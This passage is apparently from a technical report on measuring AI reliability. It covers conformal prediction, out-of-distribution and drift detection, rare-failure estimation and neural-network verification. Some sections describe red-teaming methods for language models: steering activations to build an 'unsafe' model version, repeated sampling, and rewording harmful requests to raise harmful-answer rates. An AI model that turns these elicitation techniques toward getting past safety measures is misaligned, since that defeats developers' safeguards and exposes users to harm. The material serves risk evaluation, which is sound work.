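
This guarantee applies to the whole sequence, not to any particular case. The misses could all occur in one bad week and be offset by unnecessarily large sets during the quiet months. A larger step size speeds up the correction but makes the sets fluctuate more. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a closely related method that adjusts the threshold q directly. With a fixed step, this method's coverage repeatedly swings close to 0% and close to 100%, even if the distribution never changes. Steps that shrink over time can prevent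 this, but they also slow the response to later shifts.

Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed target, coverage fell far below 90% at times, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive version, coverage stayed about as close to 90% as it would if errors were independent. But Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so a short run of misses would hardly change the average. Volatility is also a favourable case because the right answer is known the next day. A hospital may wait weeks to confirm a diagnosis, and it may never confirm some.

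### An application to optimisation software

Conformal prediction is easiest to justify when the same kind of problem recurs and someone can check the answers later. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) applies it to programs that find the cheapest way to run a power grid or plan deliveries. These programs often find the best solution early and spend the remaining time proving that nothing better exists. In one power-grid problem, the program found the best solution after about 57 seconds but ran for nearly 120.

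Clarke and Stellato trained a neural network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best one, and they stop the program when the estimate falls below a threshold. They set the threshold by conformal prediction on problems already solved to completion. Because the network makes many estimates during a run, the program has many chances to stop too early. They therefore score each calibration run as a whole, so the guarantee covers the solution at the moment the program stops.

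On six families of problems, the method reduced solving time by over 60% while guaranteeing, with 95% probability, a solution within 0.1% of the best one. The guarantee holds only for new problems from the same distribution as the calibration problems, so a new power line or an unusual pattern of demand could invalidate it. An operator could watch for this by letting a random sample of runs finish and counting how often stopping early would have given a solution outside the 0.1% limit.

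### Language-model outputs

A language model can score every option in a multiple-choice question, so split conformal prediction works as usual. Open-ended writing has far too many possible answers to list. Calibrating each word separately is also a problem because each word depends on the words before it, and *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) describes this dependence as incompatible with exchangeability.

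Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto avoided both problems in 2024 by calibrating whole answers. They split an answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score and delete those below a cutoff. For each calibration question, they find the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. With 99 questions and an error target of 10%, applying the 90th smallest of these cutoffs to a new answer gives at least a 90% chance that no false claims remain. The guarantee is again an average over questions, and the method can meet it by deleting most of an answer.

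Huang uses a conformal method to let a small model answer a question when its answer is likely to match a larger model's, and to pass the question to the larger model otherwise. This saves computation, but the method measures agreement with the larger model rather than correctness, so a mistake that both models make counts as a success.

The distribution of scores can also change even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) covers eight small language models and four datasets. The researchers varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Changing these settings after calibration altered the scores enough to break the guarantee. Tests that used the same settings for calibration and evaluation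 substantially overstated how reliable the models would be in use. An operator who compresses a model to reduce costs therefore needs to calibrate it again.

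## Can a system recognise inputs unlike its training data?

Calibration, selective prediction and conformal prediction all rely on new cases resembling the old ones. Their guarantees would be safer to use with a way to flag cases that don't. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to do this for each input. It scores how unfamiliar the input looks and raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold. The system can then abstain or call in a person, as it would when its confidence is low.

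### How detectors score an input

The simplest score is the highest class probability. If an image classifier gives no label more than 40%, the detector treats the image as unfamiliar. This requires no extra training, but probabilities show only how the labels compare with one another. With two labels, raw scores of 4 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 14 and 11. The energy score also takes account of their overall level:

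E(x) = −ln Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for label i. The energy is −4.05 in the first case and −14.05 in the second. The detector treats the first input as less familiar, on the assumption that familiar inputs usually produce high raw scores.

Other detectors measure distance. Before a network scores the labels, it converts an image into a list of numbers called features. Developers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how features vary around those averages. For a new input with features φ(x), the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

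min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to a deviation in a direction that hardly varies among training images.

Developers can also train the network on examples of foreign inputs, a method called outlier exposure. They collect unrelated images and train the network to spread its probability evenly over all labels when it receives one. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that this helped a small network detect most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the outliers used in training. It also reduced the network's accuracy by over 10% on altered images of objects it had been trained to recognise.

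Generative models can fail at this task even though they learn how probable each input is under the training distribution. In 2018, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in their training data. An input can have a high likelihood without being typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the likeliest sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, although a real record would contain about 600 heads. A detector that flagged only unlikely sequences would therefore accept 1,000 heads as normal.

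Li and colleagues add that detection requires comparing how likely an input is under the foreign distribution with how likely it is under the ordinary one, and a generative model supplies only the second. In their example, ordinary data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data one centred on 2. A model that fits the ordinary data perfectly ranks points by their distance from 0, so it rates a random foreign point as less familiar than a random ordinary one 86% of the time. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 does so 92% of the time, because it ranks points by how far they lie to the right.

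### Nearly familiar and plainly foreign inputs

The 86% and 92% in that example are the models' AUROCs. The other common measure is FPR95, which is defined in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets the threshold to catch 95% of foreign inputs and reports the share of ordinary inputs that also trigger an alarm. Li and colleagues set it to accept 95% of ordinary inputs and report the share of foreign inputs that the detector misses. Papers don't always make clear which definition they use, so an FPR95 of 60% can mean either that 60% of ordinary inputs trigger an alarm or that the detector misses 60% of foreign inputs.

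The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark separates "near" from "far" foreign inputs. For networks trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the near sets show objects from other categories, and the far sets contain plants, surface textures and a broad mix of other photographs.

Three papers give results on these sets. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compares 23 detectors, including its own, PRISM, which combines features from early and late layers of a network. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents InterNeg, a detector that uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. InterNeg measures how well an image matches the names of the known categories compared with 2,000 words for other things. During use, it also learns from images that it confidently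 classes as outside those categories. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) adds a signal, PLUS, to existing scores such as GEN, which is based on class probabilities.

| Detector | Source | AUROC, near | AUROC, far | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Krumpl and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.81 | 81% | 66% |
| Energy | Krumpl and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.51 | 95% | 96% |
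| Mahalanobis distance | Krumpl and colleagues | 0.77 | 0.94 | 76% | 32% |
| PRISM | Krumpl and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.94 | 77% | 30% |
| InterNeg | Xu and colleagues | 0.82 | 0.97 | 65% | 17% |
| GEN + PLUS | *Don't Replace, Complement* | 0.85 | 0.92 | 53% | 37% |

The first four rows are averages for one standard network, ResNet-50. The scores in the other rows may reflect a better network as well as a better detector. Even at the highest near score, 0.85, the detector puts about one pair in seven in the wrong order.

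The gap between near and far is partly a matter of definition, because Zhang and colleagues sorted the ImageNet test sets by how hard they were for detectors. Some of the near images also belong to categories the network was trained on. Krumpl and colleagues found that PRISM matched a hot air balloon to the known category "balloon" and a cruise liner to "ocean liner", and the benchmark counts both matches as misses.

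Inputs that are obviously unlike the training data can also be hard to detect. When Krumpl and colleagues gave the photograph classifier handwritten digits, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.16, so it usually ranked the digits as more familiar than real photographs. On the far sets, with the same type of network, energy scored 0.89 in the 2023 benchmark but 0.51 in the table, while Mahalanobis distance scored 0.74 in the benchmark and 0.94 in the table. The most likely reason is that the two studies used copies of the network trained in different ways. An operator who retrains a model therefore can't assume that its old detector still works.

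Results also carry over poorly between applications. On images from keyhole surgery, using the highest class probability to detect foreign inputs gave an AUROC of 0.40. A detector tuned on examples of foreign inputs averaged 0.98 on medical images and 0.54 on ImageNet. PRISM was more consistent, averaging 0.94 across everyday, medical and industrial images without any such examples.

### Why most alarms can be false

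Suppose that one input in 1,000 is foreign, and that a detector catches 95% of foreign inputs and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are foreign, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, are real. In general, if a share π of inputs is foreign, the detection rate is d and the false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

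πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be real. The detector in this example is already much better than those in the table. Its FPR95 would be 5% under either definition, while the lowest in the table is 17%.

False alarms may be acceptable if they are easy to handle. An operator who sends 5% of inputs to a person reduces the number of foreign inputs that go unchecked from 100 to 5 in every 100,000. But if the system gets those five wrong, it still misses a target of one failure in 100,000. Reviewers who see more than 50 false alarms for every real one may also stop checking carefully.

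The operator can control the false-alarm rate using only ordinary data, by setting the threshold as in conformal prediction. The 95% detection rate has no such guarantee, because it depends on which foreign inputs the system receives.

### When detection is possible in principle

In 2022 Zhen Fang and colleagues asked when a method can learn to detect foreign inputs from ordinary data alone. They call detection learnable for a family of cases if the method's error approaches that of the best available rule in every case as the training data grow.

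Recognising foreign inputs is impossible in general if they can look like ordinary ones. Suppose that 10% of ordinary pictures and all foreign pictures are blurred. If half of all inputs are foreign, the best rule flags every blurred picture and is wrong on 5% of inputs. If only 1% are foreign, that rule is wrong on 9.9% of inputs, while flagging nothing is wrong on only 1%. The training data contain only ordinary pictures and so are the same in both cases, which means no method can learn the best rule in each case.

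Fang and colleagues proved a necessary condition, which is that a single rule can reach both the lowest possible error on ordinary inputs and the lowest possible error on foreign ones. The example fails this condition. Flagging nothing makes no mistakes on ordinary pictures, and flagging every blurred picture makes none on foreign ones, but no single rule avoids both kinds of mistake.

Even if ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap, a detector that can use only rules of limited complexity can fail when there are infinitely many possible inputs, because foreign inputs can lie where none of those rules separates them from ordinary ones. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives an exact condition for a simple case with one known class, finitely many possible inputs and no overlap. The available rules must include every possible rule, except perhaps the one that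 flags everything. A method can then store all the ordinary inputs in the training data and flag anything else. This works once the data contain practically every ordinary input, which is unrealistic for photographs.

Fang and colleagues also proved more useful positive results under stronger assumptions. One result assumes that ordinary data can come from only finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single rule can come close to the lowest error both on ordinary inputs and on every kind of foreign input that might appear alongside them.

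Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the earlier theory too pessimistic, since detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which requires one sample size to work for every case, from a non-uniform version that lets the required amount of data vary. Under the non-uniform version, OOD detection becomes learnable in several settings where it had been shown to be impossible. The uniform version is still more useful for a reliability claim, because developers need to know in advance how much data is enough.

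### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A classifier may recognise a dog in a strange cartoon but confuse two breeds in an ordinary photograph, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not reliably detect errors. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built from classifiers measure whether the classifier is uncertain which known label to choose, or whether the features it computes are unusual, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar.

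Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it pictures of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. The network had not needed to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for both were nearly the same. Detectors based on class probabilities could also barely distinguish ImageNet photographs showing several objects from images unlike the training data, with an AUROC of about 0.6, because the network's predictions were rightly uncertain about which object to name.

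Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- **Larger models** helped slowly. To estimate the best that any feature-based detector could do, they trained a classifier directly on the features of both ordinary and foreign images. Even with a very large model trained on images from the internet, its AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on near images, and practical detectors did worse.
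- **An extra "anything else" label** worked only for foreign objects like those in training. A network that had learned the label from cups and skyscrapers applied it to bottles and cans but not reliably to hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring uncertainty about the model itself**, as ensembles do through disagreement, became less useful with more ordinary data, because the data then left less room for disagreement.

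One reply is to define foreign inputs more narrowly. Zhang and colleagues count an image as foreign only if its correct label is not among the classifier's labels, so the classifier is bound to get it wrong. A blurred dog is not foreign under this definition, because it is still a dog. But a detector then has to notice new objects while ignoring changes such as blur. All the methods Zhang and colleagues tested had serious difficulty when corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of known objects were added to the ordinary test images.

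Another reply is that an alarm can be useful without predicting an error. Reliability claims cover only their stated operating conditions. A system may be right outside those conditions, but there may be no evidence that it will be, so a hospital could reasonably want a doctor to check such cases. This is a good reason to use detectors, but it doesn't address the failure in the experiment with dogs, where the detector didn't flag anything as unfamiliar.

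### Detecting drift in a batch

Some shifts involve no unfamiliar inputs. When system B's subgroup grows from 1% to 20% of cases, every new case is of a kind found in the training data. Detecting this change requires comparing many inputs at once.

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv, in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual approach. Testers run a reference sample and a window of recent inputs through the network, then compare its outputs or features. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes one output at a time and finds the largest gap

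max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. With d outputs, testers divide the permitted false-alarm rate by d, as they do when certifying several groups. Another test, maximum mean discrepancy, compares all the outputs together and can detect a change in how they combine.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. It sets confidence thresholds that a known share of ordinary inputs should pass, and raises an alarm if too few inputs in the window do. Suppose 90% of ordinary inputs pass a threshold, and the alarm is raised when 16 or more inputs in a window of 100 fail. Without a shift, 4% of windows raise a false alarm. If the share of inputs that fail doubles to 20%, 87% of windows raise an alarm. The full method uses ten thresholds and doesn't need the reference sample once they are set. It took about a hundred-thousandth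 of the computation of the best earlier method.

A change in the inputs may be harmless. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of a network that stayed almost 100% accurate when the corners of handwritten digit images were blacked out. In a set of heart disease records, by contrast, each variable's distribution looked similar before and after a change of hospitals, but a model's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.42.

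The Detectron, Ginsberg's test for harmful shifts, trains new classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data and disagree with it on the new batch. The new classifiers disagree with the model more when the training data leave the answers for the new inputs open, which is called underspecification.

Ginsberg tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of the same categories on which models are less accurate. In 100 calibration runs, each with 50 unseen images from the original collection, he found the level of disagreement that only 5% of runs exceeded. With 50 unlabelled images from the newer collection, disagreement exceeded that level in 83% of runs, so the test missed this subtle shift in 17%. Like every test that uses only inputs, it cannot detect a pure concept shift.

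### Delay and false alarms

An operator who monitors a stream of inputs has to repeat the test, so false alarms accumulate. With a 5% false-alarm rate per test and a new batch every hour, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 71%. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection of a real change.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed an efficient compromise in 1954, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. After each observation x, the operator updates a running total:

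Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln(q(x) / p(x)))

Here p(x) is the probability of the observation before the shift and q(x) is its probability afterwards. The alarm sounds when W reaches a limit h. Suppose a detector normally flags 5% of inputs and a shift would raise this to 10%. Each flagged input then adds 0.69 to W and each unflagged one subtracts 0.054, but W never falls below zero.

If observations are independent, false alarms are on average at least eʰ inputs apart. The delay after a real shift is roughly h / D, where D is the average amount that each input adds after the shift, 0.0207 in this example. With h = 6.9, false alarms are on average at least 1,000 inputs apart and the delay is about 330 inputs. Doubling h to 13.8 doubles the delay to about 670 inputs, but false alarms are then on average at least a million inputs apart.

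Small shifts take far longer to detect. In the base-rate example, one foreign input in every 1,000 raises the share of flagged inputs only from 5% to 5.09%. If false alarms must be at least a million inputs apart, a CUSUM designed for exactly that change would need about 1.6 million inputs to detect it, and about 1,600 foreign inputs would have arrived by then.

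## How can failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests be estimated?

A failure can also be very rare among inputs of familiar kinds, where neither a drift monitor nor an ordinary test is likely to reveal it. If a failure has probability p, an estimate from n independent uses has a relative standard error of about

1 / √(np)

With random sampling, estimating a failure probability p to a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p uses, or 100 billion uses if the probability is one in a billion. Importance sampling, multilevel splitting and extreme-value extrapolation can need far fewer, but testers must know something about where failures occur or how risk varies between cases. If they are wrong about this, the estimate can be much too low.

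### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, testers run the system under conditions where failures are common and then correct for how unusual those conditions are. They replace the ordinary distribution P with another distribution Q, called the proposal, and weight each case drawn from it:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ) · 1(xᵢ), where w(x) = P(x) / Q(x)

As before, 1(x) is 1 if the system fails on x and 0 otherwise. The weight is a density ratio, as when reweighting old test data, but here the testers choose Q. Averaged over many repetitions, the estimate equals the true failure probability, provided that Q gives some probability to every case in which the system can fail.

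Suppose that a simulated car meets fog on one drive in 10,000, crashes on a tenth of its foggy drives, and never crashes otherwise. Its failure probability is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary drives have a 90% chance of containing no crash. The testers therefore simulate fog on half of the drives:

| Drive | Share in ordinary use | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.01% | 50% | 0.0002 |
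| No fog | 99.99% | 50% | 2.0 |

In 10,000 drives there are about 500 crashes, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is 500 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in 100,000, which matches the true rate. Its relative standard error is about 4%. Ordinary testing would need about 53 million drives to reach the same precision.

### A missed failure mode

Now suppose that low sun shines straight into the car's camera on one drive in 5,000, and that the car also crashes on a fifth of those drives. The true failure probability is then five in 100,000. The testers don't know about the problem, so their 5,000 drives without fog include only about one with glare, and there is an 82% chance that no glare crash occurs. If none does, they still estimate one in 100,000, a fifth of the true value. If one does, its weight of 2 raises the estimate to 21 in 100,000, about four times the true value. The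 estimates are right on average, but any single test will probably give one that is far too low.

The test results would not reveal this. All the observed crashes have the same weight, and the standard error calculated from them is still 4%. The true relative standard error is about 180%, worse than the 141% of an ordinary test of the same size. If the testers had simulated only foggy drives, they would have estimated one in 100,000 however many drives they ran.

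Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts:

relative variance = (1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of tests under Q that end in failure, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures under Q differs from the mix in ordinary use. In the example with fog alone, r is 0.05 and χ² is zero. Adding glare raises χ² to about 1,600. Searching harder for failures increases r, but a search that finds only the easiest failures also increases χ². The observed weights can't show that χ² is small, because unobserved failures contribute the most to it.

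### Tests of simulated agents and real cars

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) applied importance sampling to a simulated racing driver, which failed if it hit a wall, and a humanoid robot, which failed if it fell. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the humanoid fell only once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough falls to learn where they happen would have taken longer than the training.

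The researchers used records from earlier in training instead, when the agents failed more often. From these they trained a network to predict the probability f(x) of failure from starting condition x, and then drew starting conditions from

Q(x) ∝ P(x) · √f(x)

This choice minimises the variance if f is exact. The square root keeps starting conditions with a low failure probability from appearing too rarely in the test. To get within a factor of three of the true failure probability 95% of the time, the method needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for the driver, and 15,000 instead of about 510,000 for the humanoid.

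This reduction in testing depends on the weaker agents failing in ways related to the final agent's failures. Uesato and colleagues could check their results against millions of ordinary episodes, which would be impractical with a real car. They suggest running an ordinary test alongside their method and using its result if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only if the failures their method overlooks are common enough for an ordinary test to find.

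In 2023, Shuo Feng and colleagues used related methods to test driverless cars. They trained simulated vehicles around the car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments, then reweighted the results by how often human drivers make such manoeuvres. A real car on a test track reacted to this simulated traffic. The team reported that the tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving. Unlike Waymo's road record, the estimated crash rate depends on a model of how people drive, and an error in the modelled frequency of a manoeuvre carries over directly to the estimate.

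### Unsafe versions of a language model

To make a language model's rare harmful answers more common, Angell and colleagues create an unsafe version of the model. They calculate the difference between its average internal activations on unsafe and safe examples, and add a multiple of that difference to its activations as it writes. Another model judges whether each answer is harmful. An answer's weight is a product over its tokens, which are words or parts of words:

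w(x) = Πₜ P(xₜ | earlier tokens) / Q(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Small differences between the original and unsafe models' probabilities at each step can multiply into enormous weights over a long answer. Mixing the two models' probabilities limits this, as does letting the original model finish an answer that the unsafe one began.

With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 ordinary answers have a 95% chance of containing no harmful one. The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

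These small probabilities can change how models compare. With the repeated sampling described in the first section, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. For two other small open models, it rose from 1.6% to 63.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) and from 1.0% to only 27.1% (Phi-4).

The judge's errors limit how low these estimates can reliably go. If the true probability of harm were one in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 1,000, there would be about ten false alarms for every harmful answer. The method produced estimates as low as five in a trillion, but the comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't confirm probabilities far below one in 10,000.

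Yang and colleagues tested rarer events by choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. In most of their tests, the event was a chosen token appearing somewhere in a short text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so they could calculate how likely a token was to appear even if it never did. They adjusted the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model, typically gave estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of repetitions.

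Including the computation needed to adjust the weights, the method used over 800 times less computation than ordinary sampling for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million. The reduction was at most 11-fold for more complicated events, in which three tokens all had to appear in any order, and the method used more computation than ordinary sampling for the more common combinations. A harmful plan can unfold in far more ways than three words can be ordered, so the single-token results are a poor guide to how much computation the method would save when testing for harmful plans.

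### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It requires a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failing, such as how near a car comes to an obstacle. If failure means reaching the level L_K, and L₀ is low enough to include every case, then

P(s ≥ L_K) = Πₖ P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to K

Testers begin with, say, 1,000 random cases and set the first level so that the 10% closest to failure reach it. They discard the rest, copy the survivors until there are 1,000 cases again, and change the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a case back below the level. Then they set the next level the same way. If reaching failure takes nine rounds, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. If the cases in each round were independent, the relative standard error would be about 28%, and ordinary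 sampling would need about 12 billion cases to match it. Copies of the same survivor are not fully independent, so the real error is larger.

In 2019 Stefan Webb and colleagues used this method to estimate how often a small random change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. The score was how far the highest-rated wrong label was ahead of the right one. Splitting works well there because the score changes smoothly with the image. Splitting can miss failures that have no early warning. If a car blinded by glare keeps a normal distance until just before it crashes, the early rounds will probably discard the drives that lead to such crashes.

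Text can't be changed by tiny amounts as an image can, so *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to unfinished answers. At regular points, the method sorts the partial answers into groups, first by the model's internal activations and later by a harm score. Each group then gets about the same number of copies, which share the group's total weight. For example, if a group with 2% of the weight gets 100 copies, each copy has a weight of 0.02%. The original model writes all the text, and the estimate is right on average however the researchers form the groups.

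But an estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single run, as in the glare example. In one test, a small model trained on children's stories produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 attempts. With 14,336 samples per run, 91% of runs gave an estimate of zero when the researchers formed groups at random, compared with 3% to 6% when they used their best groupings. Even with the best groupings, the estimates had a standard deviation more than one and a half times their average, and the method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The reference value came from only 13 toxic stories in about a million, so the test can't show whether the method is accurate to within a few per cent.

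Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if testers widen the definition of failure after sampling. They estimated the probability of a toxic story, then lowered the toxicity score that counted as a failure and reused the same samples. The table gives failures per 100,000 stories:

| Definition of failure | Ordinary sampling | Angell and colleagues' method | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
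| Original | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Slightly wider | 6.6 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Wider | 12.2 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Widest | 28.9 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

Importance sampling was accurate for the failures it targeted but found less than half of the widest set of failures. Testers who knew about the wider definition of failure could build a new proposal distribution for it. The result is more worrying for harms that testers haven't yet thought of.

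### Estimating from a model's internals

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, asked whether testers could estimate the probability of a rare failure without finding an example. They gave random inputs to small language models that always output the most likely next token, and estimated how often the models would output a particular token. The true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

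Two of the methods use importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the token. A third, quadratic logit decomposition, splits the model's internal activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method assumes the parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

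Importance sampling did better overall. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that Wu and Hilton used the known true probabilities to correct the methods' estimates before scoring them. Testers would not have those probabilities in practice. Without the correction, importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest tokens, while quadratic logit decomposition tended to overestimate their probabilities.

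Parulekar and Liu instead apply multilevel splitting to the activations, which, unlike text, can change by tiny amounts. Their estimates were less biased but varied more in accuracy from token to token. Some were far too low because the distribution they fitted to the activations was wrong in the tails. The better method depends on how harmful each kind of error is, and a regulator worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer the one that overestimates.

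Methods that use a model's internals could be most useful when failures exist but searching can't find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the code's probability can be estimated by treating the output as random.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

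The methods described so far estimate the probability of a specified event, whereas Jones and colleagues estimate how risky the worst query will be when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. They first measure each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but they still show which queries came closest to causing a failure.

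Extreme value theory describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, after converting each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds, the Gumbel shape implies a straight line for large n:

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b

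They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n. On this line, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 12 for the riskiest query in 100 (a probability of about 0.0006%) and 9 for the riskiest in 1,000 (about 0.012%). It has shrunk by a quarter, so the forecast is 6.75 for 10,000 queries (about 0.12%) and 5.06 for 100,000 (about 0.63%).

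The main experiments used 100 to 1,000 test queries, written by a model to draw out dangerous information, to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. That method does worse because the shape of its curve depends mainly on ordinary queries, which are a poor guide to the most dangerous ones.

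The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000, averaged on the same logarithmic scale. Many of these large errors must involve very small probabilities, because the average absolute error was below 0.02 in every setting. A developer could therefore use such a forecast as an early warning, but could hardly use it to certify a strict limit.

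Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence to save computation, although a model could express the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues propose their sampling method as a way to use less computation when measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

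A straight line through ten points also can't reveal a kind of query that the test missed. If one query in 10,000 were of a kind that always produces a harmful answer, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 90% chance of containing none. A deployment with 90,000 queries would receive about nine of them. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, so they do not show whether the line stays straight over billions of queries.

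### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and study only the effect of having more of them. Angell and colleagues show that a change in wording alone can greatly change the estimated risk. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in eight million in the original wording and 28% in the most dangerous of the 25 rewordings. The lower figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but when the researchers sampled answers to the rewordings with the highest estimates, harmful answers did appear sooner.

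A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from users who phrase the same request differently. Estimates over many wordings may do better. Angell and colleagues calculated the chance that at least one of n new queries has a harm probability above τ as

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries with a harm probability of at most τ. They estimated F from 30% of the rewordings and predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. However, they had divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "new" queries had close relatives in the first group. Real users may ask about subjects that the test never covered, and attackers will look for whatever wording works. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast with queries that arrive after release, which would help with gradual changes but might be too slow for a sudden attack.

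Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a much wider distribution that gives at least a small probability to anything the model might receive. By the reweighting argument, if inputs could be up to 1,000 times as common in use as in the wide distribution, testers would have to show a failure probability below one in a billion on the wide distribution to guarantee a limit of one in a million in use. Researchers have so far checked estimates at that level only in small models and for simple events, such as a chosen token appearing.

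## What can be proved about a neural network's behaviour?

Sampling can show that failures are rare, but not that there are none. A formal proof can sometimes show that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in a chosen region, including inputs that would occur once in a billion uses. The proof doesn't depend on how often each input occurs, so a covariate shift within the region can't invalidate it. But someone first has to state precisely what correct behaviour is.

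### What a verifier takes in and returns

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes in a trained network f, a region D of possible inputs, and a specification, which states precisely what the output must be like. It tries to establish that

f(x) meets the specification for every x in D

For image classifiers, the usual specification is local robustness, which requires the network to give the right label to every image that differs from a labelled photograph by at most ε in each pixel value. Pixel values usually have 256 levels, so an ε of 2/255 lets each value change by up to two levels.

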